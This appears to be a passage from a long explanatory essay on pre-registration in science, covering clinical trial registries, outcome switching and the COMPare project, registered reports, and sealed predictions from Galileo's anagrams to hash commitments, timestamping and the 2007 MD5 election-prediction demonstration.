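Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 2,000 times. Kaplan and Irvin also found a sign that the freedom to choose an outcome could explain it. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, and two showed a benefit on the primary outcome itself. If their researchers had been free to choose the outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a benefit, almost the same share as before 2000.

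Several other explanations for why fewer of the later trials found benefits don't fit well. The later trials used a placebo slightly more often than the earlier ones (64 percent versus 60 percent), so tougher comparisons with effective drugs don't explain the decline. At least 23 of the 25 later trials had some company support, and company influence should have made results look better. More precise methods should have made real benefits easier to detect. Nearly all the later treatments had support from earlier studies, so few were untried ideas.

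Unpublished failures can't explain most of the drop either. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main articles from 84 trials and found that ten had never been published. Even if all ten trials were from before 2000 and showed no benefit, the success rate for that period would still have been 17 out of 40, or 43 percent.

The lists of trials show that the early and later trials also differed in what they measured. About half of the early trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without saving lives, while only four of the later ones did. This doesn't fully explain the fall in the success rate, because the rate also fell among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from seven out of 14 to one out of 21.

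Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that better routine care may have made it harder for new treatments to improve outcomes further. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of registration, because none of the early trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were. To isolate the effect of registration, researchers would need to compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

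The dates also make the case for registration weaker than the table suggests. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so their researchers couldn't have entered them on ClinicalTrials.gov in advance. They registered before publication, which may have been early enough to stop them from choosing a favorable outcome, but the study doesn't establish that. Thirteen of the 25 appeared before the journals' rule took effect in 2005, and only one of those showed a benefit. The journals' rule therefore can't have caused the drop, although the NHLBI had adopted registration early.

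A low success rate is also normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that the treatment did significantly better on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 such trials, or 28 percent. Registration probably contributed to the fall from 57 to 8 percent, but these 55 trials can't show how much.

### Late entries, missing results and no fines

Many researchers still register late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the journals' rule. Researchers had registered only 64 percent of them in advance. They had posted results in the registry for 46 percent and published articles on more. Within five years, they had reported results somewhere for 81 percent. Turner and colleagues add that many journals that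 officially support the rule still publish unregistered or late-registered trials.

Compliance with the American law is better but far from complete. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 percent.

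The newest official figure comes from the FDA (2026), which announced in April that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That looks slightly better than the 36 percent missing in 2020, but the two figures may cover different kinds of trials. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA didn't say which years it had examined. The FDA's figure also doesn't show how many results were posted late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that results from 6,763 studies linked to drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 took, on average, longer than the one-year limit to appear.

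Public institutions sometimes disclose less than companies. European rules also require results within a year, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, sponsors posted results within three years for only 21 percent of public-sector trials that finished in 2021, compared with 69 percent of private-sector trials. Even if a university hospital has no drug to protect, it may have no staff whose job is to post results.

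The FDA has barely used its strong powers to enforce the law. It can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. At that rate, a trial in violation for a year could cost its sponsor $3.65 million. Turner and colleagues cited an estimate from the Oxford tracker that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

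Before it can impose a fine, the FDA normally sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and then gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, which publicly lists the formal notices, showed no fines.

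Yet the few formal notices suggest that a credible threat can work quickly. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, after the company had ignored an earlier letter. RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines* reported that Acceleron posted its trial's negative results within a day.

In March 2026 the FDA tried a milder approach, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asking them to comply voluntarily. It has also continued to send individual noncompliance letters, including to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA asked Duchesnay for the results of a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

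Sponsors do much better with some studies that the FDA requests individually. The FDA often asks a manufacturer for further studies when it approves a drug. In an analysis that RAPS reported in July 2026, manufacturers had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the great majority of the results.

### What the denominator reveals

Registration has improved much more than the posting of results. *Reporting summary results in clinical trial registries*, which presents WHO guidance from 2025, describes the same pattern internationally. One likely reason is that a company has to register a trial before it knows the outcome. It may still hope to publish every trial, so the journals' threat to refuse unregistered work applies to all of them. By the time results are due, the company knows which trials have failed and may not want to publish them, so the threat of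 refusal no longer matters for those trials. Someone other than the journals has to check for missing results and be able to punish the sponsor.

Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for regular audits and for holding individuals accountable. The Oxford tracker now does part of this by naming the sponsors of overdue trials and counting how many days late the results are. It can detect a missing result only because the trial is already registered. If registration were voluntary, a company could avoid the tracker by never registering the trials it might want to hide.

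A complete registry would have made the antidepressant record much less convincing, even without the missing results. A reader who found 51 journal articles, 48 of them positive, would have known that another 23 trials existed. The true success rate would be 65 percent (48 of 74) if all 23 had failed and 96 percent (71 of 74) if all had succeeded. A cautious reader would assume a rate near 65 percent instead of the 94 percent found in the journals.

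But the FDA's figure of 51 percent was outside that range. A reader who knows the denominator can tell that 23 trials are missing, but not that eleven articles presented unsuccessful trials as positive. Finding those requires comparing each article with the outcome its authors registered.

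## Outcome switching and the COMPare project

Outcome switching means reporting a different measure of success from the one fixed in advance, without saying so. Many of the misleading antidepressant articles did this. Researchers can leave out a planned outcome, add a new one, or measure a planned one at a different time. They can also swap a primary outcome, which they had planned to judge the treatment by, for a secondary one they had also planned to measure.

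Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare it with a placebo on ten unrelated outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. By convention, they call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes passes this test is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

Half of such flukes make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one apparent benefit among the ten outcomes is lower, about 22 percent. That is nine times the 2.5 percent chance that researchers would have of reporting a benefit from a useless drug if they had to stick to a single outcome.

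Readers who know there were ten outcomes can correct for this by asking for stronger evidence. If they count a result only when chance would produce it less than 0.5 percent of the time, the 40 percent falls to about 5 percent. Readers who see only the successful outcome have no reason to apply the correction.

*Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?* (Goldacre, 2016) discusses a trial of moderate drinking in adults with type 2 diabetes. The researchers had registered "glycaemic control", meaning control of blood sugar, as the primary outcome. Goldacre took this to mean HbA1c, a standard blood test for average sugar levels over the past few months. HbA1c did not change significantly, and the trial report listed it as a secondary outcome. Fasting blood sugar and an index of insulin resistance did change significantly, and the report presented both as primary outcomes,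 although the registry entry mentioned neither. The journal's editors replied that the researchers had defined blood-sugar control differently from Goldacre. They may be right, since fasting blood sugar is a reasonable measure of it, but the registry entry was too vague to confirm this.

### Evidence from protocols and registries

Outcome switching was common before public registries existed. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) studied 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, comparing each trial's protocol, or research plan, with its published articles. In 62 percent of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. The true share may be higher, because Chan and colleagues used the latest version of each protocol and so would have missed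 any changes made in earlier revisions.

The Danish researchers also tended to report their significant results more fully. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for nonsignificant ones when the outcome measured a treatment's benefit, and 4.7 times as high when it measured harm. With odds 2.4 times as high, researchers who fully reported half of their nonsignificant results would fully report about 71 percent of their significant ones. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who answered said no, despite clear evidence that they had.

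Registries later let outsiders make the same comparison without access to private protocols. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, cites a 2009 comparison in which the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31 percent). The effect of the change was clear in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favored a significant result. *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Ewart, Lausen and Millian, 2009) also found undisclosed changes to primary outcomes in 31 percent of 110 trials, and to secondary outcomes in 70 percent.

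### Sixty-seven trials in six weeks

These studies gave overall rates, but readers of a particular article couldn't tell from them whether its outcomes had changed. In 2015 a group at the University of Oxford started a project called COMPare to inform those readers. The group checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, and wrote to the journal about each one with misreported outcomes. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

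*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team checked each trial. One member looked for a public protocol dated before the trial started or, if there was none, a registry entry from before that date. They listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each one. A second member checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

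The 67 trials had 915 planned outcomes, and 386 of them (42 percent) were left out of the articles without disclosure. The articles also included 365 new outcomes that weren't identified as new. Another five outcomes appeared at the wrong level, such as a primary outcome reported as a secondary one.

| Journal | Trials | Trials misreported | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
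|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 20 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The best-known result, that 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) misreported their outcomes, makes the problem sound worse than it was. The average trial had about fourteen planned outcomes, and a single undeclared omission counted as misreporting. Thirteen trials (19 percent) left out at least one primary outcome, which is more serious. The differences between journals are also less certain than they look, because the *BMJ* and *Annals* published only eight of the trials between them.

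COMPare showed that authors often changed outcomes without telling readers, but it didn't measure whether the changes made treatments look better. The evidence that such changes favor significant results comes from the earlier studies.

The team followed its own rule when it fixed its main measures in a protocol, added two more at the end, and declared both additions in its paper. It also put its assessment of every trial online, where researchers and editors had good reason to look for mistakes. They found two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies.

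### Fifty-eight letters

The journals published 23 of COMPare's 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted the letters they received online immediately, although *Annals* showed them only to registered users. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days. It gives readers two weeks to submit a letter about an article, but some of COMPare's letters appeared more than six months after the trial was published.

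NEJM rejected all 20 letters that COMPare sent it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published the correspondence, in which a deputy editor, Dan Longo, said that the journal had little room for letters and had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. He added that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry entry and the protocol. That was possible for most NEJM trials, since 19 of the 22 had a public protocol from before the trial. But few doctors will spend hours checking an article before they rely on it, and most would probably assume that the journal had already checked it.

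*JAMA* complained that the letters were repetitive and didn't say enough about which outcomes were wrong. COMPare removed the repetition and listed every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

The letters led to only one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*, for REEACT, a trial of computerized therapy for depression. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed the researchers' replies in a companion paper, also called *COMPare*. Twenty teams replied to the published letters, and eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three teams said they should have updated the registry to match their article, which would have left readers of the article no better informed.

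COMPare may have influenced one journal's rules. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with their trials. Lewis, in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, presented this as following COMPare's findings, but the journal said it had already planned the change. COMPare had hoped to keep monitoring the journals but gave up because the work took so long and the journals rejected most of its letters.

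### Which objections hold

Several editors and researchers defended changes that COMPare had never objected to. The *Annals* editors wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". An experienced trial researcher, commenting on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response*, asked whether Goldacre would have complained about Alexander Fleming's unplanned discovery of penicillin. COMPare answered that researchers may change or add any outcome as long as they disclose it in the article.

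More recent evidence supports both sides of this exchange. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval, for reasons including the pandemic, new clinical guidance and slow recruitment. Changes are therefore normal, but declaring them is also practical, since the trials' final reports mentioned 74 percent of the 190 changes to outcomes. However, these reports were much longer than journal articles, and the trials' researchers gave a reason for only 24 percent of all changes.

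*NEJM* and *JAMA* said that articles didn't have room for every outcome. COMPare replied that the articles included an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes. That reply is weaker for *NEJM*, whose articles added about three undeclared outcomes each but left out nearly ten. Still, researchers can put the remaining results in an online appendix, which COMPare accepted, and can tell readers in one sentence that some outcomes are missing from the article.

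The *Annals* editors also argued that registry entries are often vague, wrong or out of date, and said they preferred protocols. COMPare also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. Readers also need the old registry entries to find out what the researchers originally planned.

The complaint about vagueness is much stronger. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) found in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* that 87 percent of the outcomes they checked in trials' original registry entries lacked part of a full definition, such as how the trial's researchers would combine the measurements. When an entry is that vague, as in the diabetes trial, a difference between the entry and the article doesn't prove that anyone switched outcomes. The trial's researchers are still responsible for the doubt, because they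 wrote the entry.

The PATHWAY-2 trial compared drugs for high blood pressure that ordinary treatment had failed to control. Its researchers said that they had published their analysis plan, and registered every outcome they reported, before they learned which patients had received which drug. If so, they couldn't have chosen outcomes to favor a particular drug, because they didn't yet know how the drugs compared. COMPare replied that authors must declare any change made after a trial starts. The article should have done so, because readers otherwise can't tell a harmless early change from a late one.

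Another team, which had measured depression and anxiety at several times over two years, objected that COMPare counted the results as 21 undeclared outcomes. Researchers can mislead by choosing the most favorable date. But results from the same patients tend to be correlated, so 21 of them give researchers far fewer chances of a fluke than 21 unrelated results would. COMPare's total of 365 new outcomes is a fair count of the undeclared outcomes in the articles, but it overstates how much freedom the researchers had to find a false success.

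The REEACT researchers said they had hidden nothing. In *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting*, they pointed out that their full report, which was free to read, had a chapter on changes to the protocol. They thought it unfair that a website about switched outcomes listed their trial as having reported only 60 percent of its planned outcomes. Drysdale, Goldacre and Heneghan (2016), in *Changes to pre-specified outcomes must be declared and explained*, insisted that such changes should be declared in the published article. The chapter is good evidence that the researchers weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a doctor who read only the *BMJ* article wouldn't have known about it. The researchers eventually accepted that they could have reported the change to their primary outcome better in the article.

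Some editors and researchers argued that the discrepancies didn't affect a trial's main result. This is often true, especially when a treatment has a large effect on an outcome that the researchers clearly chose in advance. But the missing outcomes can matter to patients even when the main result is sound. One NEJM article on two drugs for kidney cancer reported four of ten planned outcomes and acknowledged that two others were missing. The six it left out included anxiety and depression after six months.

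COMPare's critics were least convincing when they disputed particular outcomes. NEJM gave journalists a list of six supposed mistakes in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One was that COMPare had marked a result as missing when the article gave a figure for "week 4". That figure came from the fourth week of treatment, but the researchers had planned to test patients four weeks after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the editors were wrong on all six points. They were judging their own work, but they published the editors' claims beside their answers, so readers can compare them.

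### Newer checks, by people and by machine

Researchers still change outcomes without declaring it. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 54 trials. It found at least one substantive change in 94 percent of them, but the most common kind was a clearer or more specific definition, which is usually an improvement. Major changes to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or substantially redefining one, are a better measure of the problem, and 48 percent of the trials had them. Of the 51 trials with a substantive change, only five acknowledged it in the registry or the article.

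Most of the changes entered the registry after the trial had collected its main data, and many after the article appeared. Researchers may have made some of the changes earlier and been slow to record them, so a late entry is not necessarily suspicious. The registry's staff also ask for fuller definitions when they review an entry, which could explain some of the late clarifications.

Other recent studies compared registry entries with published articles. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) reports that primary outcomes differed in 8 of 45 trials and secondary outcomes in 30. The study used the last version of each registry entry, so these figures leave out earlier changes. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement.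 Researchers had registered only 13 in advance, and only 4 of those reported a single primary outcome that matched the registered one.

Language models could make such checks much cheaper. Ying and colleagues used them to compare the original registry entries of 150 trials with the latest entries, which included results. People doing the same comparison found that 20 percent of the original outcomes had disappeared and 34 percent of the latest ones were new. The models correctly identified 96 percent of the missing outcomes and 98 percent of the new ones, at a cost of between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. One model, GPT-4o, took about a minute and a half per trial.

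At that price, a journal could check every trial before publishing it. But the system compares two versions of a registry entry, so it wouldn't detect an article that differed from both. Editors would need to extend it to articles and then act on the discrepancies it found. Most of the five journals in COMPare were unwilling to act even when COMPare had done the checking for them.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

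A registered report is a stronger safeguard because the journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. The researchers first submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for improvements while there is still time to make them. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan or justify any departure from it. The reviewers later compare the finished article with the plan, and the researchers must label any additional analyses as unplanned.

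This removes much of the temptation to switch outcomes, since a failed prediction no longer makes the study harder to publish. It also means that people who already know the plan check the article.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Some registered reports directly repeated earlier experiments, perhaps because other researchers doubted the original results. Without these, the figure for registered reports was still only 50 percent.

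The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the format itself. Researchers chose whether to submit a registered report, and they may have preferred the format for risky ideas because an ordinary journal would reject the paper if the idea failed. The two groups may also have studied different subjects.

But a difference in the ideas can't easily explain the 96 percent. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80 or 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles had been true, about 10 to 20 percent of the studies should have failed to support theirs. Only 4 percent did, so authors or journals had probably left out many failures, or authors had presented them as successes.

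Registered reports don't guarantee a complete record either. Researchers can withdraw an accepted study after seeing a disappointing result, and readers will know only if the journal has made the accepted plan public or announces the withdrawal.

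## Sealed predictions and the 2007 election demonstration

A trial registry fixes a claim in advance by publishing it. Some claims have to stay secret for a while because a rival could copy them or a published forecast could change the outcome. Seventeenth-century scientists dealt with this by publishing their discoveries as anagrams.

In July 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a smaller companion on each side. He wasn't ready to publish, so he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a 37-letter anagram. In November he revealed the solution, *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi* ("I have observed the highest planet three-formed"). If someone else had announced the discovery in October, Galileo could have unscrambled the anagram to prove he had made it first.

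According to MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars*, Kepler tried to solve the anagram before he knew the solution. He rearranged the letters into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a clumsy greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. His version is one letter off by MathPages' count, but its letters match Galileo's exactly if u and v count as the same letter, as they did in Latin. If another astronomer had then found moons around Mars, Galileo could have used the same 37 letters to claim that discovery too.

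Robert Hooke published four discoveries as anagrams in 1675. One was *ceiiinosssttuu*, the letters of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force") in alphabetical order. This is Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it. The fourteen letters have about 605 million arrangements, too many to try by hand, but a rival who already suspected the law could have checked it in a minute. In *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012), the historian Mario Biagioli reports that Hooke later explained this anagram and left others unsolved. Hooke could therefore take credit for the ideas that worked without disclosing any that failed.

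Mathematicians knew that anagrams could have more than one reading. BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* reports that in 1668 John Wallis called for a standard that would stop people from giving a cipher a meaning its author hadn't intended. Christiaan Huygens had already suggested a limit of sixty letters.

### How a modern commitment works

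A modern commitment uses a hash instead of an anagram. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of a text file containing the line "Hello World!" begins with 03ba204e.

Suppose that in March a forecaster expects Company A to buy Company B, and wants to prove it later without moving the share price now. The forecaster would take these steps:

1. Write the statement precisely enough for others to judge: "Company A will announce an agreement to buy Company B before January 1."
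2. Have a computer generate a salt, which is a random string of, for example, 32 characters, and add it to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the file and publish it where an outsider will record the date.
4. After the event, publish the whole file, including the salt.

Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one from March. The forecaster must keep the exact file, because even an extra space would change the hash.

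*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the two properties that make a commitment secure. It must be hiding, which means that it reveals nothing about the statement until its author opens it, and binding, which means that the author can't open it to a different statement. Kepler's reading shows that Galileo's anagram wasn't binding, and Hooke's anagram hid his law only from people who hadn't thought of it. Balan and colleagues suggest that AI developers could commit to their training data this way, so that a regulator could check it later without the developer making it public.

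The salt is necessary because people can guess short statements. *Commitments*, a university lecture by Everts, uses the example of playing rock-paper-scissors over the phone. If Alice sends Bob the hash of "rock", Bob can hash all three words, see which one matches, and answer "paper". The takeover forecast has the same problem. A trader could list a hundred likely takeovers, word each in a hundred ways, and compare all 10,000 hashes with the published one in less than a second.

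A long list of possible statements does little to keep a sealed prediction secret if some are far more likely than others. In an example from Brown University, one player commits to a guess at a number, and an opponent who knows that the player likes to use friends' birthdays needs to try only a few dates to find the guess.

With a salt, the trader must also guess the random string. If each of its 32 characters is a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 2^128 possible salts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer testing a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A four-digit salt would multiply the trader's work by only 10,000.

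Even with the salt, a forecaster who wanted to switch to another statement afterward would need two different files with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision.

### Who vouches for the date

A hash by itself doesn't show when its author computed it. A forecaster could wait until the companies announced the takeover, write the "prediction", and post its hash on a personal website under a date in March. The file would still match the hash. File dates are no better as evidence, since the file's owner can change them.

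Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to date a file without trusting anyone. The simplest arrangement is a service that keeps a copy of each document and records when it arrived. But the service could read the documents, lose them, or help a client by entering a false date. If clients send only a hash, the service can't read the documents, and if it sends back a signed, dated certificate, it has no records to lose.

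To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates in a chain. Each certificate includes details of the one before it, and each client learns who came next. If a client bribes the service in December to issue a certificate dated March, a skeptic can ask the client who came next in March for their certificate, which won't contain the briber's hash. To avoid detection, the briber and the service would have to fake a chain longer than any skeptic would bother to follow.

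Their other scheme doesn't need a central service. The document's hash selects several users at random, and each of them must sign the date. If one user in ten is willing to lie and the scheme selects twenty, a cheat would have to try about 10^20 documents to find one that selects only liars.

The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), and has printed hashes from its chain in the *New York Times*. To change an old date, someone would have to replace every library's copy of the newspaper.

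OpenTimestamps is a free service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers, instead of a newspaper. *OpenTimestamps announcement*, by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, explains how the service avoids paying for a separate transaction for each file. Its servers hash users' submitted hashes together in pairs, then pair and hash the results until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Only the top hash goes into the ledger, and each user keeps the series of hashes that connects their file to it. In a batch of 10,000 files, that series has about fourteen hashes.

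The servers can go offline, but they can't produce a false date, because the date comes from Bitcoin. Todd estimates that the date is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough for a forecast about next year's election, but not for one about a match this afternoon. According to a talk at SFSCON (2025), a free-software conference, dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps.

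### Twelve winners with one hash

On November 30, 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner. They published the MD5 hash of a PDF that named the winner and promised to release the PDF after the vote. MD5 was an older hash function that was still in wide use.

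Further down the page, they admitted they were cheating. They had prepared twelve PDFs, each naming a different winner, all with the hash 3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80. The ten they showed included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They kept the other two hidden and challenged readers to reconstruct them. If they hadn't confessed, they could have published the Obama file after the election and deleted the rest.

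The trick relied on MD5 reading a file in blocks and keeping a running summary of everything up to that point. The final summary becomes the hash, so two files of the same length will have the same hash if they reach the same summary at the same point and are identical from there on. In 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed how to produce such collisions, but theirs were between strings of random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues later found a way to take any two documents and calculate meaningless data to add to each so that their summaries would match. In the PDFs, they put this data in a hidden image.

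Kelsey and Kohno (2006), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, had shown how to extend this from two predictions to any number. The method works like a knockout tournament. One collision gives two documents the same summary, another does the same for a different two, and a third joins the two pairs. Each collision leaves one fewer distinct summary, so twelve documents need eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and one ordinary computer, so all eleven took at most about three weeks. The cryptographers first made eight PDFs, then added four more, including one for Al Gore, after the announcement that he had shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize.

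A reader who received only the Obama file could not have found the other names in it. An expert might have wondered why a one-name document contained a hidden image full of random data, but nothing in the file would have proved that eleven other files existed.

Kelsey and Kohno's full attack doesn't require the forecaster to prepare predictions in advance. The forecaster prepares many summaries that all lead to the same final hash, and publishes that hash. After the event, they write down what happened and search for extra data that connects the text to one of the summaries. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise for programmers, applies this to the scores of all 2,430 games in a Major League Baseball season, which have too many possible combinations for anyone to prepare a file for each.

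SHA-256 resists these attacks because nobody has found a practical shortcut for producing collisions, and its hashes are too long for brute force. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. That is about 2^64 attempts for MD5, which has 128-bit hashes, and 2^128 for SHA-256, which has 256-bit hashes. There are also 2^128 possible salts in the takeover example. Todd supports his confidence in such hashes by quoting the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued from physics that no computer could try every 256-bit key. That argument overstates the safety margin because finding a collision takes far fewer attempts than trying every key, but 2^128 attempts are still far out of reach.

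Researchers may eventually find a weakness in SHA-256 too. In 2007 Stevens and colleagues expected that SHA-1, another common hash function at the time, would probably fail, and in 2017 a team that included Stevens produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. But a similar weakness in SHA-256 would not necessarily let forecasters replace predictions whose hashes they had already published. The 2007 demonstration worked because Stevens and colleagues prepared all twelve files before they published the hash. Finding a new file that matches a published hash is much harder, and there is still no practical way to do it even for MD5.

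### Sixteen sealed forecasts

A forecaster can also cheat without breaking the hash function, by sealing many predictions and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Suppose there are four yes-or-no questions about the coming year: whether a merger will go through, whether a central bank will raise interest rates, whether the governing party will win an election and whether a new rocket will reach orbit. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of answers. The forecaster writes down all sixteen, gives each its own salt, and timestamps the hashes on the same day.

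At the end of the year, exactly one of these forecasts is right on all four questions. The forecaster opens it and doesn't mention the other fifteen. Readers can confirm that the file matches its hash and that the timestamp is genuine. A single forecast made by tossing a coin for each question would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right on all four. The sixteen forecasts together were certain to include one that was, so the result is not evidence of skill.

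Todd warned about this limit of timestamps when he discussed a colleague who later denies what he wrote in a chat. Someone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the conversation.

Sealing predictions is much cheaper than mailing them. To get ten tips right in a row, the newsletter swindler would need only 1,024 sealed forecasts. A laptop can produce these in a moment, and he could show the winning one to everybody.

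He needs fewer forecasts when some outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose each of the four questions has one answer with an 80 percent chance, independently of the rest. He can seal one forecast with all four likely answers and four more that each change one of those answers. He then has an 82 percent chance of a perfect record (0.8^4 + 4 × 0.8^3 × 0.2).

Counting the published hashes may not expose the trick. The forecaster can combine the sixteen hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the top hash. To open one forecast, the forecaster then reveals the file, its salt and the four hashes that connect it to the top. Those four look like random characters, so readers can't tell what the other fifteen files contain. With OpenTimestamps, readers can't even tell whether the other files are the forecaster's, because an honest user's proof also contains hashes from strangers' files. To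 rule this out, readers would have to accept only a published hash of the complete file.

### Rules for opening

The remedies are rules about how many forecasts people may seal and when they must open them. The most basic rule is that a forecast counts only if its hash is in one public registry, run like those for clinical trials. Readers would then see that the forecaster made sixteen entries and opened one. Huygens made a small list of this kind in 1669, when he deposited anagrams of fourteen propositions with the Royal Society. The Society still has the page, *Discoveries in anagrams*, and anyone with access to it could later count how many he had explained. But a list of hashes shows only how many entries there are, so readers couldn't tell whether the fifteen unopened ones were contradictory forecasts or honest ones about events that haven't happened yet.

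A fixed set of questions removes this doubt. If everyone has to answer the same four questions and can enter only once, the forecaster must choose one of the sixteen sets of answers. In 1690 the mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz set a similar contest, in which everyone had the same deadline to find the curve of a hanging chain. According to BSHM, Huygens wanted the contestants to exchange sealed answers before anyone revealed a solution, so that nobody could suspect another of copying. The drawback of fixed questions is that a forecaster with an unusual insight can't get credit for it unless the organizer happens to ask about it.

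People who can choose their own questions or enter more than once should have to open all their sealed predictions by a set date. Of the sixteen forecasts, one will have four correct answers, four will have three, six will have two, four will have one and one will have none. That makes 32 correct answers out of 64, the number expected from flipping a coin.

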